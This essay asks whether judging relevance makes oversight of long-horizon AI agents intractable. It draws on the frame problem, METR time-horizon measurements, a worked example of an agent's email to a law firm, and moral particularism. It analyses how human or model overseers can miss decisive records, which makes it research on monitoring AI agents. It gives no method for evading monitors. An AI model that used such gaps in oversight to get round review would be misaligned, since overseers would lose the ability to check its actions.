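# Whether judging what context is relevant makes oversight of long-horizon AI agents intractable

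## The question and the argument for intractability

A long-horizon AI agent is a language model, together with the software that runs it, that works on one job for hundreds or thousands of steps, sometimes over days or weeks. People give it instructions, grant it permissions and revoke some of them, while the agent accumulates facts, tool results and its own notes. Each of these items is a record, and whether the agent's next action is acceptable can depend on a record from weeks earlier. An overseer, which may be a person, another model or both, has to judge whether the action is acceptable. It is an open question whether an overseer can find and weigh the relevant records with a practical amount of effort.

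One answer is that oversight of these agents is intractable because it is so hard to work out what is relevant. This worry goes back to the frame problem, a puzzle from early AI research that philosophers broadened into the question of how any reasoner limits itself to what is relevant. The argument about oversight has its own premises, which are easier to follow with some knowledge of how these agents run.

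### How a long-running agent works

A language model only reads and writes text, so it needs other software to send an email or edit a file. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, calls that software the harness. It includes the control loop, the sandbox where tools run, the code that reads and writes memory, and the logic for recovering from errors. At each step, the harness assembles a text from the job description, the recent history and whatever else seems useful, and passes it to the model. The model replies with an action, such as a search, a command or a draft email. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the history and starts the next step.

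The model can read only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. The window is measured in tokens, pieces of text that average a little less than a word. A long job produces more text than the window holds, so the harness keeps a store of all the records that belong to the agent's work, whether or not the model can currently see them. Retrieval selects a few records from the store and puts them in the context window. Compaction shortens the agent's history, usually by replacing the older parts with a summary.

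Chen and colleagues complain, fairly, that the field's vocabulary conflates three properties. A long horizon is a property of the task, measured by the number of steps it needs. A long context is a property of the model. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, and means that information available at one step or session is still available at a later one. A harness can complete a very long task with a short context window by summarizing heavily, at some risk to correctness, and a model with an enormous window can still start every session with no information from earlier ones. So a bigger window does not by itself guarantee that a permission given in the first week is still available to the agent in the fifth.

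The overseer can judge an agent's actions before or after they happen. If it approves them beforehand, the harness holds an action such as an email or a payment until the overseer decides whether it is acceptable. This can prevent harm, but the agent sits idle while it waits. If the overseer reviews actions afterwards, it works from the transcript of what the agent did. It can then take longer and use facts that emerged later, but it can't undo actions such as sending an email.

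*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a tool for reviewing transcripts on a single agent run. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, received a brief based on an unpublished machine-learning paper and had to produce a finished manuscript of its own. It made about 554 tool calls, launched 79 sub-agents (helpers that each take on part of the job), received 57 messages from a human operator and went through 8 compactions. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the sub-agents' work. A person who spent two minutes approving each of the main agent's tool calls would need more than eighteen hours, and that would not include reviewing anything the sub-agents did.

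### How long the tasks are now

The usual measure of task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the time horizons of the best public models had reached several working days of human effort and were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour.

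METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human expert time, at which the model has a predicted 50% chance of success. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to attempt it, then fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The curve is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(*b* log *t* − *a*)), where *t* is the human time, *p* is the chance of success, and *a* and *b* are fitted to the model's results. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which log *t* = *a*/*b*.

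The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than the exact length of any horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the variation between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could really be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. On 228 tasks and 26 AIs, the relation was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes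 to 5 hours. Today's horizons are well above 30 minutes, outside the nearly flat range.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task in human hours, and METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can run by itself. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR also designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or a familiar code base. An overseer therefore has very little accumulated history to search in a benchmark task. The time horizon is good evidence that agents can do long work, but it doesn't tell us much about how hard that work is to oversee. Pilditch and colleagues give a better guide to the length of actual runs. They say that an agent on an AI research task may operate by itself for days or weeks, make thousands of tool calls and delegate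 to hundreds of sub-agents.

### The email to the law firm

An invented case shows the difficulty in miniature. A company has an agent that looks after its contracts. On day 34 a manager asks the agent to email a contract draft to an outside law firm. The store holds thousands of records by now, and three of them matter:

- **R** (day 2): the agent must not send email to anyone outside the company.
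- **E** (day 19): the law firm is exempt from that ban.
- **V** (day 30): the exemption is withdrawn.

Suppose the people who issued these had the authority to do so, the manager cannot override them, and nothing else in the store affects the matter. R is a standing constraint, a rule meant to hold for the rest of the job. The right verdict is that the email is forbidden. Here is what an overseer would conclude as it reads the records one at a time.

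| Records in view | Verdict | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Permitted | No |
| R | Forbidden | Yes |
| R and E | Permitted | No |
| R, E and V | Forbidden | Yes |

Reading more of the store does not steadily bring an overseer closer to the truth. In the third row, the overseer knows more than in the second, and everything it has read is genuine and on topic, but its verdict has changed from right to wrong.

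A record is decisive if the overseer must see it, given what else it has seen, to reach the right verdict. V is decisive for an overseer that has seen R and E, but not for one that has seen only R, which would correctly forbid the email anyway, though on incomplete grounds. Because whether a record is decisive depends on what else the overseer has seen, nobody can go through the store once and label each record "decisive" or "not decisive".

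Finding V does not settle the question for the overseer either, because a fourth record, from day 33, might have restored the exemption. No such record exists in this case, by stipulation, but the overseer does not know that. It has to look for one or have some reason to think that looking is unnecessary.

### Two senses of "intractable"

Computer scientists and managers both call problems intractable, and they mean different things by it.

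In computer science, a problem is intractable when the work it takes grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the input. If the store holds *n* records, reading each one once takes *n* steps, and comparing every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Both are polynomial, as is any amount of work that stays below a fixed power of *n*. But checking every possible combination of records means checking 2^*n* combinations, so each new record doubles the work. A store of 1,000 records has 499,500 pairs and roughly 10^301 combinations, which is more than any computer will ever be able to check. Claims of intractability normally concern the hardest stores of each size, so they can be true even if almost every store that a real company builds up is easy.

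In the manager's sense, oversight is intractable when it takes more time or money than the overseer can spend. This depends on who the overseer is, what its time costs and how much is at stake. Pilditch and colleagues have this sense in mind when they argue that reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion to the volume of transcripts and the pace of new models. A reviewer who reads 250 words a minute would need 650 hours, or about sixteen working weeks, to read their 13-million-token run once, assuming a token is about three quarters of a word. Reading time grows only in proportion to the length of the run, so a task can take polynomial time and still be intractable in the manager's sense.

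Evaluators use models as judges because a model can read the same transcript far faster than a person. But someone then has to check the judge's work. Pilditch and colleagues point out that a judge model produces more text for somebody to interpret, can overstate its confidence, and can make errors that are hard to verify. Its context window is also limited.

A task can be intractable in either sense without being intractable in the other. Comparing every set of three records in a store of 1,000 is polynomial work, but it takes 166,167,000 comparisons, which at one a second would last more than five years. Checking every combination of records is work that grows exponentially, but 20 records have only about a million combinations, and a machine that checks a thousand a second finishes in under twenty minutes. So a proof that the work grows exponentially would not show that any particular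 overseer is unable to do it, nor does an overseer running out of money show how the work grows.

### The argument in five premises

A pessimist about oversight can put the case like this:

1. Any record in the store could bear on whether an action is acceptable.
2. Whether a record does bear on it depends on the other records, so settling relevance exactly takes too much work.
3. No shortcut picks out the decisive records reliably.
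4. An overseer that misses a decisive record has failed.
5. The overseer must do the search alone.

Therefore, oversight of long-horizon agents is intractable.

The first premise determines how much the overseer must search. The pessimist argues that the overseer can't stop after reading records of a known kind, such as those in a folder marked "permissions", because what matters may not look like a permission. For example, a tool result from day 12 might show that the law firm's old email domain has lapsed and that a stranger has since bought it. That would make the email unacceptable even though no one wrote it down as a rule.

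The second premise concerns how the records interact, rather than how many there are. METR draws a related distinction in explaining what counts as a long task. Searching ten million words for a few isolated items doesn't count, because many people could divide the work. Debugging a complex system does, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. If an overseer could judge the relevance of each record separately, the search would be tedious but easy to divide. The pessimist thinks it is more like debugging, because a helper who had only E, or only V, could not tell what it meant for the email.

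"Too much work" in this premise can carry either sense of intractable, and the meaning of the conclusion depends on which one the pessimist intends. In the growth sense, the conclusion is about how much work the hardest cases take as stores get larger. In the cost sense, it is about budgets, and whether it is true could change from one year to the next.

The third premise denies that a rule of thumb would be good enough for an overseer that cannot determine relevance exactly. Suppose the full text of V is "The arrangement from the 19th has ended." A search for "email" and the law firm's name would retrieve R and E but miss V, which is the case in the third row of the table. A rule that favors recent records could retrieve V, from day 30, but miss R, from day 2. The overseer would then learn that an arrangement had ended without seeing the ban that made it matter. The premise claims that every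 practical rule, not just these two, fails often enough to matter. Researchers can measure how often real monitors miss things.

Without the fourth premise, which sets the standard for oversight, a search that finds the decisive records 99 times in 100 might count as adequate. The pessimist insists on the premise because a single miss can cause irreversible harm. If the overseer overlooks V, the draft goes out and the company cannot get it back.

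Last, the argument assumes that the overseer has only the raw store to work from. The agent does not have to name the permission it is relying on, no one at the company keeps a current list of the rules in force, and whoever issued V did not go back and strike out E. The overseer therefore has to connect a day-30 message to a day-2 rule on its own, when it decides about the email.

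## The frame problem

AI researchers and philosophers have argued about the frame problem since 1969, and the name now covers three problems. The logical problem is how to write down what an action leaves unchanged. The computational problem is how to update a large body of facts without checking each one. The epistemological problem is how a reasoner can know what is relevant to its task and when it has considered enough. Researchers have largely solved the logical problem and have workable ways around the computational one. The argument that judging relevance makes oversight intractable depends on the epistemological problem, which philosophers still dispute.

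### Writing down what stays the same

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two AI researchers, raised the logical problem in 1969. They wanted a computer to deduce the results of actions from formulas that describe what each action does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a small example with two formulas, which in plain words come to this:

- If someone paints an object a certain color, the object then has that color.
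- If someone moves an object to a certain place, the object is then in that place.

Suppose object A is red and stands in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but the formulas yield only half of that. They put A in the garden, but they do not rule out that moving an object changes its color, so nothing follows about whether A is still blue. The obvious repair is to add formulas for the non-effects, called frame axioms:

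- If someone moves an object, it keeps the color it had.
- If someone paints an object, it stays where it was.

Two actions and two properties need only two frame axioms, but the number grows quickly. With *M* actions and *N* properties there are *MN* pairs, and every pair in which the action leaves the property unchanged needs an axiom. Most actions change few properties, so the total is almost *MN*. For example, if there are 50 actions and 1,000 properties, and each action changes two properties, then describing the changes takes 100 formulas and the frame axioms add another 49,900.

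People seem to rely instead on a single default, that things stay as they were unless there is evidence that they changed. Someone who learns that A was moved into a pot of paint has to drop the conclusion that A kept its color. Classical logic cannot express such a default because it is monotonic, meaning that an extra premise never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion.

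The early versions had trouble when defaults conflicted. In the Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described in 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. If a loaded gun stays loaded by default, the victim dies. But if a living person stays alive by default, it follows just as validly that the gun somehow came unloaded during the wait. Later logics dealt with cases like this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

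The email to the law firm is a case of default reasoning. The ban from day 2 (R) stays in force by default, the exemption (E) cancels it for one recipient, and the withdrawal (V) cancels the exemption, so the verdict changes back and forth as the overseer reads on. A non-monotonic logic applied to all three records would give the right answer, but it would not help the overseer find a missing record. The default is safe only if nothing in the whole store shows a further change, and an overseer that has read R and E but not V knows only that it has not found one.

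The philosopher Jerry Fodor also doubted the assumption behind the default, that most actions leave most things alone. Setting off a bomb in a room changes nearly everything in it. Even for milder actions, whether most things stay the same depends on which properties one lists. Fodor invented the property of being a "fridgeon", which every particle has whenever his fridge is switched on, so flipping the switch changes every particle in the universe. The property "permitted" is a little like "fridgeon". A one-line notice that all exemptions granted before March have lapsed would change what is permitted for hundreds of recipients without naming any of them.

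### Letting sleeping dogs lie

A compact set of formulas can still require a lot of computation. For example, a robot with a database of facts about a kitchen must correct the database when it takes a teacup out of a cupboard. It needs to update the cup's location, but it would waste a lot of time if it also checked the air temperature, the date and the color of the teapot after every movement.

Most programs of this kind use what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. They change the entries for whatever the action is known to affect and leave the rest as they are. The computation required then depends on how much has changed, and hardly at all on the size of the database.

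The sleeping-dog strategy fails when an action has a side effect that nobody listed. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup out of the cupboard with a spoon resting in it. The robot's goal has nothing to do with spoons, so its database still lists the spoon as being in the cupboard. The contracts agent could make the same mistake when it learns that a stranger now owns the law firm's old email domain. A harness using this strategy would update the entry for the domain but leave unchanged an older note that lists an address at that domain as safe.

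So updating with this strategy takes little computation, but a robot that uses it cannot establish that it has revised everything that needed revising. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", and it is where the computational problem becomes the epistemological one.

### Dennett's three robots

The best-known illustration comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1984 paper *Cognitive Wheels*. It describes a robot named R1 whose spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 finds the room and the key, then pulls out the wagon holding the battery. The bomb is also on the wagon. R1 has this fact in its memory but doesn't infer that moving the wagon will move the bomb, so it brings the bomb out with the battery.

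The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before it acts. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the color of the walls, but the bomb explodes while the robot is working on a proof about how often the wheels will turn. Their third robot, R2D1, sorts implications by relevance so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. The bomb explodes while the robot is still outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its list of things to ignore.

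An overseer could repeat any of these mistakes. It makes R1's mistake if it approves the email based on R and E even though V is in the store, and R1D1's if it traces the consequences of every record. It makes R2D1's if it uses a filter that has to examine every record to discard most of them. This last mistake is the easiest to build into a system by accident, because such a filter saves the overseer much less work than it seems to.

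Dennett concludes that a good reasoner must ignore most of what it knows without first going through it all. Extra knowledge does not help. He imagines R1D1 with perfect knowledge of the probabilities: 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.5 that the door opens outward, 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon when it moves. Only the last number matters, and R1D1 still has to find it among the others. A "walking encyclopedia", Dennett writes, will walk over a cliff despite its knowledge of cliffs, unless it is designed to find the right facts at the right time.

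Giving a deductive system statements about relevance does not help either. Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who pointed out that such a system would still derive all the unwanted conclusions, along with statements about how irrelevant they are.

### Why relevance is hard to pin down

Fodor gave the classic version of the pessimist's first premise in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), where he compared working out the consequences of an action with confirming a scientific theory. He argued that in both cases nobody can set limits in advance on what could turn out to be relevant. In chess, by contrast, the rules and the position on the board fix what can matter. Fodor called reasoning without such limits "informationally unencapsulated", and he thought it a fundamental barrier to explaining human thought as computation.

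The claim that anything could be relevant is easy to overread. It means that for any fact you pick, there is some situation in which that fact would matter. It does not mean that every fact matters in every situation, or even that many do. The contracts agent has thousands of records and only three of them bear on the email. If Fodor is right, the overseer cannot rule out the others as a class before it looks. But how many records it has to read also depends on how well it can search, and Fodor's claim leaves that open. (Holists about moral reasons make a related claim about what can count for or against an action.)

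A designer might respond by writing rules of the form "in this context, consult these facts". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, argued that such rules need further rules without end, so the programmer faces "a regress of contexts". If the job of the robot with the teacup is to make tea, it matters that the cup is now ready to fill, but if its job is to clean the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. So the robot has to recognize its context before it can apply a rule about what is relevant. But it can recognize the context only by picking out the relevant features of the situation, and which features are relevant depends on some broader context.

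Defenders of classical AI expect the regress to stop somewhere, and they can point to programs that work. Their critics answer that those programs worked in narrow settings, where the designers knew beforehand which facts could matter. Dreyfus thought that people escape the regress because they do not consult a list of facts. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes the diagnosis that the frame problem arises in part from assuming that internal representations guide intelligent behavior. On this view, skilled people respond directly to what matters in a familiar situation. Some researchers who start from biology go further and argue that any attempt to compute relevance is circular.

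### Search engines and rules of thumb

The fact that anything could be relevant does not by itself show that the search is intractable, because a process can be open to any information and still take little computation to run. A search engine, for example, rules nothing out in advance, yet it can find the pages that mention both "banana" and "mandolin" among several billion in a fraction of a second, because it has indexed the pages beforehand and does not have to read them again.

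The usual objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses, is that somebody had to type in "banana" and "mandolin". The puzzle was how a reasoner works out that those two things, out of everything it knows, bear on its task. This is a good objection, but it is less damaging to an overseer than to a robot starting from nothing, because the email supplies the overseer's first search terms. Those bring up only R and E, but E carries a date, and a second search for that date finds V, which refers to "the arrangement from the 19th". Each record can supply the terms for the next search. The method fails when a decisive record shares no word, name or date with anything the overseer has found so far, and the objection then applies in full.

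Another reply is that a reasoner need not foresee every consequence of its actions. McDermott observed that people often fail to do so even when they have all the information they need, as beginners at chess do. Theories of bounded rationality, which go back to Herbert Simon in the 1950s, accept such failures and describe how to reason well with limited time and computing power. A bounded reasoner can use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to examine a few promising facts and then stop.

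Fodor answered that a heuristic needs a boundary between what it considers and what it leaves out, and that deciding where to draw the boundary is the original problem again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with him on this point and cites Chow (2013) in support. It is easy to design a heuristic that takes little computation. An overseer that reads only the ten newest records will never run out of time, but it will miss the ban from day 2. Such a heuristic is useful only if the decisive records tend to fall inside its boundary.

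Fodor's answer is a stronger objection to a theory of the human mind than to an engineering project. A theory of the mind has to explain how people draw the boundary as well as they do. The designers of an oversight system don't need to understand why a boundary works. They can guess at one, test it on cases where they already know the right verdict, and move it if it excludes too many decisive records.

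The weak point is that their tests cover only the kinds of cases they thought of. Dennett has a similar worry about "frames" and "scripts", stored stereotypes of familiar situations that make a program check some features and treat the rest as normal. Programs built this way behaved sensibly as long as events followed the stereotype, but when events didn't, they typically could not recover until a designer patched them. A checklist for outgoing emails could fail the same way.

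Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, do not accept that Fodor stated a real problem. They take the concerns behind it seriously but think he framed it wrongly, and they call his version the "loosest and grandest reinterpretation of all". They concede that relevance theory, their own account of communication and cognition, does not solve the problem as he defines it.

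### What an overseer inherits

The robots in these arguments have to keep a whole picture of the world up to date while they decide what to do. An overseer has a smaller job. It answers one yes-or-no question about one proposed action, so it does not have to invent a plan or revise all its beliefs afterwards. Its material is also finite. R1D1 could deduce facts about walls and wheels forever, but an overseer with enough time could read every written record in the store.

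The yes-or-no question also stops some of Dreyfus's regress. The kitchen robot had to know whether it was making tea or cleaning before it could tell what mattered, but the overseer's purpose, to find out whether the action is acceptable, is fixed from the start. Some of the regress remains, though. An email to a law firm might count as sharing a confidential document, seeking legal advice or opening a negotiation, and the company might have different rules for each.

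Dennett's robots also had to act before a bomb went off, whereas an overseer that approves actions beforehand can usually hold the email while it keeps searching. It can also refuse whenever it is unsure. Refusing by default would protect an overseer that had found only R, or nothing, but not one that had found both R and E, because that overseer has found a genuine exemption and has no particular reason to be unsure.

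So the overseer still has to work out which records to consult and when to stop. In one way its position is worse than a person's, because the frame problem is most severe for a machine that stores its knowledge as separate sentences. An agent's memory is often stored this way, while Dennett says that nobody believes human memory is. If Dreyfus is right that people avoid the problem because they do not rely on stored sentences, that does not help an overseer whose evidence consists of them.

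On the other hand, a store is far easier to reorganize than a brain. Dennett remarks that even an encyclopedia gains a good deal from its organization. If the harness had linked V to E and E to R when the records came in, an overseer that found any one of them could have followed the links to the other two.

### Tests on language models

Two studies from 2025 tested how language models handle problems of this kind. Both used models that are now well behind the best, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but their designs are still instructive.

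*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tested 12 models, one of them in two versions, for a total of 13 conditions. Each model received the same prompt five times. It had to act as a city guide for a visitor who wanted to go to the library. The prompt listed ten facts, including an old café, mimosa in bloom, an apartment building that might collapse, train delays, and a distant building whose windows had started flashing. The model had to say which facts affected the route and which it could ignore. The prompt then added that the path near the café was closed and that the visitor also wanted to take a train to a museum afterwards. This update made the café and the train delays, which had hardly mattered before, highly relevant.

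Oka had GPT-4o score the answers on six criteria, such as the selection of relevant information and the handling of updates, for a maximum of 60 points. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The best of the small open models, Phi-3, averaged 28, and Phi-1 scored zero every time. Oka concludes that some closed models are beginning to show a substantial ability to answer the problem.

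One prompt and one judge are not much evidence for that conclusion. GPT-4o graded its own answers as well as the other models', and no human checked the scores. The compressed version of Phi-3 scored 9 points below the ordinary version, and Oka suggests that small differences in style may be the reason. If style can change a score by 9 points, the 6.6-point gap between o3 and GPT-4o is weak evidence that they differ in judging relevance. Millière and Buckner (2026) also caution in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a model can succeed on a benchmark and then fail when someone makes a trivial change to the task, so success is only provisional evidence of the underlying ability.

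The bigger limitation for oversight is that the prompt listed all ten facts and asked which of them could be ignored. Oka tested whether a model can filter a short list. An overseer also has to put the right records on the list and think to ask which ones can be ignored.

Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, tested something closer to the original frame problem, which is keeping track of a changing situation. They used three sets of puzzles about simple worlds containing objects such as blocks, trucks and crates. The model reads a description of the starting state and a sequence of up to 19 actions, then answers questions about the result. They compared ordinary prompting with their own method, ProRAC, which calls the model separately for each action and has it write out the new state of every object before the next action.

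ProRAC often helped. On questions about the full state of Depots, a world of trucks and crates, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 74% to 95%. But on the same kind of question in Visitall, a world with many connected locations, accuracy fell from 80% to 53%. Wu and Liu suspect that the models had trouble extracting what they needed from the description of Visitall, which lists every connection between locations. This is weak evidence because the explanation is a guess, but it fits Dennett's point. ProRAC rewrites everything at every step instead of leaving unchanged facts alone, and that becomes harder as the world gets more crowded.

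The models sometimes changed the state of an object that the action didn't affect, or failed to change one that it did. They also missed indirect effects. When someone lifts a block off another block and puts it on the table, the lower block becomes free, but a model might record only what happened to the block that moved. An overseer would make much the same mistake if it read that an exemption had been withdrawn but didn't notice that the old ban applied again. Wu and Liu describe these errors but don't count them, so the study can't show how common each kind is. It does show that a model can be given every fact it needs and still get the consequences wrong.

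*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) offers a possible reason. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes text upward through a fixed stack of layers. According to the paper, each update to a tracked state must happen in a higher layer than the last, so a long enough chain of updates runs out of layers. Writing the state down between steps, as ProRAC does, should ease this limit, because the written state starts again at the bottom of the stack.

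The limit is looser for some tracking problems. The paper cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that the number of layers these problems need grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. Following one exemption as people grant and withdraw it is one of these easier problems, as long as all the messages are in the context window.

### Do language models escape the problem?

Recent writers disagree about whether language models have overcome the frame problem. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) argues that they have not, and that current statistical AI is as stuck as symbolic AI was. *Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) makes a more hopeful argument, that a system can learn what is relevant from feedback as it interacts with a physical or abstract environment. That seems right for mistakes the system finds out about. But an overseer that wrongly approves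 an email may never find out, and then it can't learn from the mistake.

The way the models work suggests a more mixed answer. Millière and Buckner explain that a transformer's attention mechanism updates its representation of each token by drawing on the other tokens, weighted by their relevance in context. The model doesn't need a rule for which sentences to consider, because it weighs everything in the context window at once. In a way this is R2D1's method, but on hardware fast enough to finish in time. The attention weights can be wrong, as the errors in the block puzzles suggest, but nobody has to specify beforehand what might matter.

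In the standard design of attention, the number of pairs of tokens to compare grows with the square of the length of the text. The agent run that Pilditch and colleagues reviewed came to almost 13 million tokens, which would make more than 80 trillion pairs for each layer of the model. That growth is still polynomial, but it helps explain why context windows are limited. A language model largely avoids having to choose what to process inside the window, but something has to choose which records to load from outside it before attention can weigh them.

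## Whether any stored record can bear on acceptability

Choosing which records to load would be easier if an overseer could rule out whole kinds beforehand. The pessimist's first premise is that it can't, because any stored record could bear on whether an action is acceptable. But "acceptable" can mean at least three things: the action is morally right, the user wants it, or the agent's instructions authorize it.

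An action can meet one of these standards and fail another. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gives the example of an agent booking a ride to the airport. The task authorizes the agent to pay, but the user may still want it to ask first. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, point to customer-service agents, which deal with many people who want different things. If each customer's wishes determined what the agent was allowed to do, a malicious customer could use it against the others.

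In the law-firm case, the email is unauthorized because V withdrew the exemption. The manager wants it sent anyway, and sending it could be morally right, for example if the firm needs the draft tonight to stop a fraud.

The first premise is most plausible for moral rightness and for what the user wants, because nobody seems able to list everything that could matter to either. Authorization is different because people create it and so can decide what counts towards it.

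### Reasons that depend on other facts

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of holism about reasons, the view that a fact that counts in favor of an action in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a remark that would be funny. Its humor is usually a reason to make it, but if the remark would also be offensive, the humor may be no reason at all, rather than a reason that the offense outweighs. A receptive audience enables the humor to count as a reason, and a gloomy mood that needs lifting makes it a stronger one.

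*Moral Particularism*, Dancy's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example in which the same fact can support opposite conclusions. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know that a drug has swapped red and blue in your vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. His moral examples are similar. A promise usually gives you a reason to keep it, but perhaps not if someone threatened you into making it. Wiping a torturer's brow is considerate, but that is no reason to do it.

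The drug is the important part of the example for an overseer because it isn't a fact about the object. Suppose we changed the law-firm case so that a personnel file showed that whoever granted the exemption had left the company the day before. The file would only take away the force of E. It would not mention email or the law firm, and it would not itself be a reason for or against sending anything, so an overseer that searched for reasons about the email would probably miss it.

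Holism is weaker than the first premise, though. Holists say that any reason could work differently in some possible case, which is compatible with some reasons working the same way in every actual case. The fact that reasons vary also doesn't imply that anything could make them vary. To establish that, the pessimist also has to show that the list of facts that can disable or reverse a reason is endless.

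### Whether principles could close the list

Dancy moves from holism to particularism, the view that moral judgment does not depend on having a suitable set of principles. Generalists, who think it does, accept that reasons may vary from case to case but say that the variation could follow a rule. On one reading of Kant, for example, the fact that an action would make someone happy counts in its favor only when the happiness and the means of getting it are consistent with the moral law.

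People with practical wisdom can judge new cases reliably. The generalists Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that this would be impossible unless a finite number of considerations can be reasons, and a finite number of enablers and defeaters affect them in regular ways. If they are right, an overseer could, at least in principle, work through a list. Some critics reply that moral wisdom doesn't presuppose a complete list, because it is a wide-ranging skill that can still fail in utterly novel circumstances. Even if the critics are right, the pessimist gains little, because an overseer whose skill fails only in very strange cases would still judge well most of the time.

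Dancy shows that writing such a list has "no obvious stopping point". The principle "keep your promises" needs a condition that the promised act isn't immoral, then another that the promise wasn't made under duress, and so on. He allows that critics might eventually run out of counterexamples, but he objects that the result would no longer be a reason, only a guarantee that it contains one. That may matter to a theory of reasons, but an overseer would welcome such a guarantee and would have a different problem, which is that nobody could tell when the list was complete.

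Other generalists look for a small core of reasons that never vary. In *Ethics without reasons?*, Crisp (2007) objects that Dancy's examples all concern reasons that are not ultimate. He finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action. Particularists, as Berker describes their view in *Particular Reasons*, think that a list of basic principles would fail even if it had 207 entries instead of seven.

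But even if the generalists are right, the overseer may have a lot to search. Utilitarianism has only one principle, yet the usual complaint about it is that an action's consequences are too many and too varied for anyone to work out in time. If suffering always counts against an action, then any record that shows whether the action will cause suffering is relevant, and that record could be a medical note, a delivery schedule or a weather report. With a short list of principles, the overseer knows what to look for but not which records contain it. So for moral rightness, the first premise survives whichever side is right about principles.

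Horgan and Timmons (2009), in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, use the frame problem itself to argue for an open list. The problem has long been an obstacle to explaining thought as computation, and they think its lessons "bode well" for the claims that exceptionless principles cannot fully capture morality and that people can master morality without them.

The inference from how people think about morality to what morality is like is doubtful. Generalists point out that a fluent speaker can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even though grammar may be a matter of rules. People could likewise follow moral principles that they cannot state. If people judge well without a complete rulebook, then the lack of one does not make good judgment impossible, which is encouraging for oversight. Whether a language model can learn the same skill is a further question.

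Even an overseer that had R, E, V and everything else relevant might have no method for reaching a decision. Berker argues that particularists must hold that no finite rule takes all the reasons in a case and gives the verdict. Berker thinks this commitment counts against particularism, because without some account of how reasons add up, it is hard to say what "counting in favor" means.

### The rowboat

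Lists of conditions are hard to finish even when they don't involve morality. McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), called this the qualification problem. To cross a river in a rowboat, you need oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. Even if you add so many conditions that the rule is almost impossible to apply, someone will still think of another.

McCarthy illustrates the difficulty with an old puzzle about getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a boat for two. He imagines a solver who keeps raising possibilities that the puzzle doesn't rule out. The solver first suggests walking to a bridge upstream. On hearing that there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When someone explains the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

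McCarthy's remedy was circumscription, one of the non-monotonic forms of reasoning that came out of work on problems like this. The reasoner assumes that the only things that prevent the crossing are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand. In logical form, where *P* is the property in question and *A*(*P*) states what the reasoner knows about it:

*A*(Φ) ∧ ∀*x* (Φ(*x*) → *P*(*x*)) → ∀*x* (*P*(*x*) → Φ(*x*))

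Here Φ is any property the reasoner chooses to try. If Φ fits everything known about *P*, and everything with Φ has *P*, then only things with Φ have *P*.

For the law firm, let *P*(*x*) mean "*x* cancels the exemption". An overseer that has read only R and E knows of nothing that cancels it. It can therefore choose a Φ that is true of nothing, and the formula then implies that nothing cancels the exemption, so the email is fine. Once the overseer reads V, its knowledge includes *P*(V). The empty Φ no longer fits that knowledge, and the smallest Φ that does is true of V alone. The overseer now concludes that only V cancels the exemption, so the email is forbidden.

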